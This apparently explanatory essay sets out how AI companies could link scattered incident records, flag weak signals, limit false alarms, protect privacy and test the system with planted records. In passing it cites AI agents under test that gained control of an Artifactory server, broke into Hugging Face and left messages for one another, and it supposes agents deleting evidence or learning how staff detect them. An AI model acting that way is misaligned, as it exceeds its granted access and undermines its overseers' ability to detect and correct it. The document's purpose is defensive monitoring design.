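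Fellegi and Sunter set two thresholds. Software links a pair of records above the upper one, rejects a pair below the lower one, and sends anything in between to a person. They proved that, for given rates of false and missed matches, this rule leaves the fewest pairs for people to check. The account in the example, with odds of 1 to 3, should go to a person.

Adding the weights assumes that the fields are independent, as with the joined signals earlier, but two sisters who share a laptop would match on everything except their email addresses. A person should therefore confirm a match before the company bans the second account or sends its conversations to the police, and staff must be able to undo incorrect links.

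The best evidence for the method comes from English hospitals, which used fixed rules to connect records of the same patient. *Probabilistic linking to enhance deterministic algorithms and reduce linkage errors* (Hagger-Johnson, Harron and colleagues, 2017) added weighted matching to these rules for about 417,000 records of children and young adults. This reduced the share of true matches missed from 8.6% to 2.4% in records from 1998 to 2003. The gain was much smaller after 2010, when the data were better and the fixed rules missed only 0.4%.

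In the same test, a stricter threshold reduced false matches in the oldest records from 3.6% to 2.5% but raised missed matches from 2.4% to 6.8%. Error rates also differed between groups. Even after 2010, the fixed rules missed 31.6% of the matches for foreign patients, compared with 0.8% when Hagger-Johnson and colleagues added the weights. An AI company should therefore check its error rates separately for different groups of users, such as those in different countries.

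Hagger-Johnson and colleagues had no outside list of correct matches, so they judged the results against a more elaborate matching of the same data. More importantly, few hospital patients try to avoid recognition, but banned users often do, so a company should expect to miss many more of them.

### Finding records that describe the same thing

Some related warnings share no identifier. One engineer may write "agents leaving notes for each other" and another "odd files on the package server". A keyword search for either phrase would miss the other record.

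Language models can compare the meaning of such descriptions. *Automating AI Failure Tracking* (Russo, Orlando and colleagues, 2025) tested this on the AI Incident Database, whose editors decide by hand which incident a new report belongs to. The study used 3,805 reports on 815 incidents and kept 475 for the test. The program turned each text into a list of numbers representing its meaning, then ranked the incidents by similarity to the new report.

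| Method | Correct incident among the top three |
|---|---|
| Ranking by shared keywords | 58.4% |
| Ranking by meaning, titles only | 77.2% |
| Ranking by meaning, titles and full text | 98.2% |

The best model ran on a computer with an ordinary graphics card, so even a small regulator could afford to use one. But the test was easier than a safety team's work, because news reports about one event usually share names, places and other details, while reports from two engineers who see different effects of one fault may share almost none. Every test report also belonged to an incident already in the database. The program always offers its three closest candidates, even when a report concerns something new, so reviewers need a button for "none of these".

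The program was less accurate when Russo and colleagues trained it on reports in order of date. With the oldest fifth of the training reports, it found the right incident among its top three 92.1% of the time. That figure dipped to 88.3% as more reports were added, then reached 95.3% with all of them. A company that buys such a tool should keep checking it as new kinds of incident appear. The company should also let reviewers open the original records, because AI tools can misread them, as the outside investigators at OpenAI found.

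### Closing, owning and reopening a case

The system should run the search automatically and show the results when a reviewer tries to close a case. For each possible match, the reviewer would choose "same", "different" or "unsure" and give a short reason. This would make the search compulsory in every case, as the broadest prescription laws do. Escalating a case should take one click, with no search beforehand.

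If a reviewer lacks permission to read a matching record, the screen should still show that the record exists, as the FBI's newer search tool does. The screen should also show whom to ask for access.

Each case also needs one named owner, who receives an alert whenever a new record matches the case. If the owner leaves, as NHTSA's screener did, or changes jobs, the case should stay on their manager's list until a colleague accepts it. When two teams disagree about who should own a case, a senior person should decide within a day or two.

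Owners may become attached to their first judgement, so somebody else should carry out the second review. Three events could trigger one:

- A new record matches a closed case.
- The company changes the rule under which it closed the case.
- The case comes up in a random sample.

The sample of closed cases sent for a second review can be fairly small. If reviewers close 10,000 cases a year and get 1% of them wrong, a random sample of 200 has an 87% chance of including at least one mistake. The second reviewer should not see the first decision or know what happened afterwards, which reduces deference to a colleague and hindsight bias.

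### Escalating weak signals that accumulate

A strong match between two accounts shows only that one person probably owns both. The system needs a separate rule for judging whether that person is dangerous. The worked example of three joined signals used likelihood ratios, but real attacks are too rare for a company to estimate those ratios well.

Using a cruder rule may be more honest. For instance, a case could go to a senior reviewer after three worrying records from independent sources within 90 days, even if each record looks minor. This would complement OpenAI's planned triggers, which depend on how severe a behaviour is. Employees should also be able to escalate a case that fits no rule.

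Some patterns concern an AI model rather than a person, and no single case would show them. Drug regulators have a similar problem with reports of side effects, because they rarely know how many people took a drug without harm. One of their screening statistics, the proportional reporting ratio, avoids this problem by using only the reports. It compares the share of a drug's reports that mention a particular side effect with the same share for other drugs.

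| | Unauthorised network access | Everything else | Total |
|---|---|---|---|
| Model X | 12 | 388 | 400 |
| All other models | 30 | 3,970 | 4,000 |

Unauthorised access makes up 3% of the reports on Model X (12 ÷ 400) and 0.75% of those on other models (30 ÷ 4,000), a ratio of 4. A common standard, which *Real-World Data on Severe Cutaneous Adverse Reactions to Drugs* applies, requires a ratio of at least 2, at least three cases and a chi-squared value of at least 4. Chi-squared measures how far the counts differ from what chance would produce, and here it is about 19. Model X meets all three requirements, so somebody should read the 12 reports.

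The UK's medicines regulator uses this ratio, according to *Privacy preserving data anonymization of spontaneous ADE reporting system dataset*. But a high ratio is only a reason to investigate. *Venous Thromboembolism and Bleeding with Temozolomide-, Bevacizumab-, and Nitrosourea-Based Therapy in Glioma*, a study of cancer drugs, treats such signals as hypotheses rather than measures of risk or proof of cause.

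The ratio can also hide a danger. If customers sent in another 600 complaints about slow answers from Model X, unauthorised access would fall to 1.2% of its reports and the ratio to 1.6, so the signal would disappear even though the model was as dangerous as before. Testing many combinations has the opposite effect and produces false alarms. With 50 models and 40 types of behaviour there are 2,000 pairs, and a test with a 5% false-alarm rate would flag about 100 of them by chance. *A Real-World Pharmacovigilance Analysis of the Safety Profiles Associated with Anti-MRSA Agents* applies a statistical correction for the number of tests.

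Raw counts are even easier to misread. Abraham, Chen and colleagues (2026), in *AI Incident Monitoring through a Public Health Lens*, explain that reports may increase because a system has become more dangerous, because more people use it or because the media pay more attention. A company can at least correct for use. If reports double from 40 to 80 while conversations rise from 10 million to 30 million, the number of reports per conversation has fallen by a third.

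Abraham and colleagues borrow their approach from epidemiologists, who are used to working with late and incomplete reports. They sort each type of AI incident into one of six phases, from "no evidenced occurrence" through rapid expansion to "rare and mitigated", and suggest a response to each. They tried this on 75 incidents with self-driving cars, reported after an average of 170 days. Statistical models alone could not determine the phase reliably, so Abraham and colleagues recommend that a panel of experts decide with the models' help. Different panels could still draw the boundaries between phases differently, since these are a matter of opinion.

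### The cost of false alarms

Any rule that selects cases for review will select many harmless ones when real threats are rare. Suppose software has flagged 1,000,000 accounts, of which 100 belong to people planning serious harm. A rule that selects 80% of those 100 accounts and only 0.1% of the rest would select 80 real threats and about 1,000 harmless accounts.

| | Real threats | Harmless accounts |
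|---|---|---|
| Flagged by software | 100 | 999,900 |
| Selected by the rule | 80 | About 1,000 |
| Missed or left alone | 20 | About 998,900 |

Reviewers get about 1,080 cases, of which 7% are real. At half an hour each, reviewing them takes 540 hours, or more than 13 weeks for one person. A large company could handle that workload, and the rule is very accurate by most standards.

A looser rule can greatly increase the number of reviews. If it caught 95 of the 100 threats but wrongly selected 1% of the harmless accounts, reviewers would get about 10,100 cases, and fewer than 1 in 100 would be real threats. The company would find 15 more threats but have to do about 9,000 more reviews, or 600 for each additional threat.

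A second stage works better. Suppose the software searches for records related to each of the 1,080 cases, and this step keeps 90% of the real threats and removes 90% of the harmless accounts. Reviewers are left with 72 real threats and 100 harmless accounts, so about 42% of their cases are real. The step also discards eight real threats that the first rule had caught. The company could sample the discarded cases to estimate how often it misses real threats this way.

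These sums assume that reviewers recognise every real threat they see. Reviewers who have just closed a dozen harmless cases may skim the next one, a problem known as alert fatigue. If they recognised only three in four of the real threats they reviewed, the original rule would lead to action on 60 threats rather than 80.

Sidhu and colleagues recommend merging duplicate alerts, ranking the rest and counting false alarms. They also recommend that companies adjust their thresholds on a regular schedule and after every major change to a model. They want outsiders to be able to audit any rule that suppresses alerts, and would forbid such rules from hiding severe alerts or new types of behaviour. The ban on hiding new types of behaviour would have helped with the message board at OpenAI, which was new in May 2026. These recommendations are untested, and none of them removes the basic problem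 that most cases are harmless.

### Privacy and security

A system that joins records about a person creates a detailed file on somebody who has probably done nothing wrong. The file may include private conversations, payment details and complaints from neighbours. Removing names gives only limited protection, because a few unusual details can identify someone.

Researchers who link medical records have developed a partial solution. In Western Australia, according to Harron and colleagues, one team uses names and other identifiers to create an anonymous key for each person. Researchers receive the key and the medical details without the names. An AI company could similarly let a small matching team see account details but not conversations, while reviewers see the conversations and a case number. A reviewer would learn the user's identity only after a decision to escalate.

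Access could have three tiers. Any reviewer could see that a matching record exists, the reviewers assigned to a case could read its contents, and a few senior staff could see identities. The system would log each search and the reason for it, so an auditor could notice an employee looking up a former partner.

Both measures bring back some of the friction the design is meant to remove. Harron and colleagues describe researchers who waited a long time for approval from several panels that reviewed much the same information. A company should therefore set a deadline of hours for urgent requests and allow emergency access that somebody checks afterwards. Logging can also discourage legitimate searches if staff think they will have to defend each one.

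Security is a further reason for caution, because a central store is a more valuable target than five scattered ones. At an AI company, an intruder might even be a model under test. If agents gained the kind of control over the incident records that OpenAI's agents gained over Artifactory, they could delete evidence or learn how staff detect them. The records should therefore be on a separate system that models under test cannot reach. Sidhu and colleagues recommend storing logs in a form that reveals any unauthorised change. An AI search assistant should be able to read the records but not alter them.

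### Confidential reports of near misses

Sometimes the only person who knows about a near miss is the one who caused it. An engineer who gave an agent the wrong permissions but fixed the mistake in time has little reason to tell anyone.

American aviation has dealt with this problem since 1976. Pilots, air traffic controllers and others can send reports of near misses to NASA, which does not regulate them. NASA's staff may call the sender with questions. They then remove the identifying details and return the part of the form with the sender's name as proof that the report was sent. The Federal Aviation Administration, which does regulate aviation, generally waives the penalty for an unintentional violation if the person sent the report within ten days. The protection does not cover accidents or crimes.

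Russo and colleagues say that aviation's incident databases, including NASA's, played an important part in raising safety standards. But aviation adopted many other safety measures over the same decades, so this is weaker evidence than a controlled test would provide.

Confidentiality makes it harder to link related reports. Once NASA has returned the sender's name, it can't ask them about a similar report a year later. An AI scheme could remove the name but keep the model version, the type of test and the technical details, which are more useful than the name for matching reports. These details may still identify the sender, because only a few companies build the most advanced models and perhaps a dozen people work on a particular test. The scheme's operator might have to delay publication or combine several reports into one summary.

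The scheme would also need a host that companies and employees both trust. A regulator that can fine companies is a poor choice because people hesitate to report to a body that can punish them, which is why NASA runs the US aviation reporting system. A national AI safety institute with no power to punish anyone might be suitable. But it could do little to protect people who report honestly unless regulators and employers agreed not to punish them.

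### Testing the system with planted records

A company can test its record system without waiting for a disaster. A small test team writes sets of related, invented records and spreads each set across different parts of the system. The team then counts how many sets the software or the reviewers connect, and how fast. This method is only a proposal for AI incident records, but airport security uses a similar one when it shows X-ray operators invented images of weapons in luggage.

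For record matching, Sayers and colleagues recommend a related check that compares the results with a sample whose correct matches are already known. Planted records provide such a sample. The results of one test might look like this.

| What connects the records | Sets planted | Sets joined | Median time to join |
|---|---|---|---|
| The same credential | 20 | 20 | 1 minute |
| The same device, but a new email address | 20 | 14 | 3 hours |
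| Only similar descriptions | 20 | 6 | 9 days |

The overall result, 40 sets out of 60, would hide that the system almost fails when there is no shared identifier. The time taken to join a set matters as much as the number of sets joined. OpenAI's agents broke into Hugging Face four days after the company restarted its tests, so a connection that took nine days would have come too late. The median time leaves out the sets that nobody joined, so the company should also report the share joined within a day.

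Twenty sets give only a rough estimate. If the system joins 14 of 20, its true rate could plausibly be between about 48% and 85%. The team could repeat the test every few months and combine the results, if the system has not changed much in between.

The test also needs decoys, records that look related but are not. Without them, a system that joined everything would get a perfect score. The team should then check whether reviewers escalate the joined sets when the rules require it. If reviewers join the records and still close the case, the fault is in their judgement or in the escalation threshold.

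Invented records may be easier to match than real ones, because the people who write them know what the system looks for. Writers from outside the team could copy the errors and gaps in real files. The test team must be able to stop a planted case before it reaches the police or a regulator, and remove it from the statistics afterwards.

Planted records cannot show whether people file records in the first place. To test that, the team could stage an event and count how many of the engineers who see it file a record. For example, a harmless program could leave messages for other agents on a test server.
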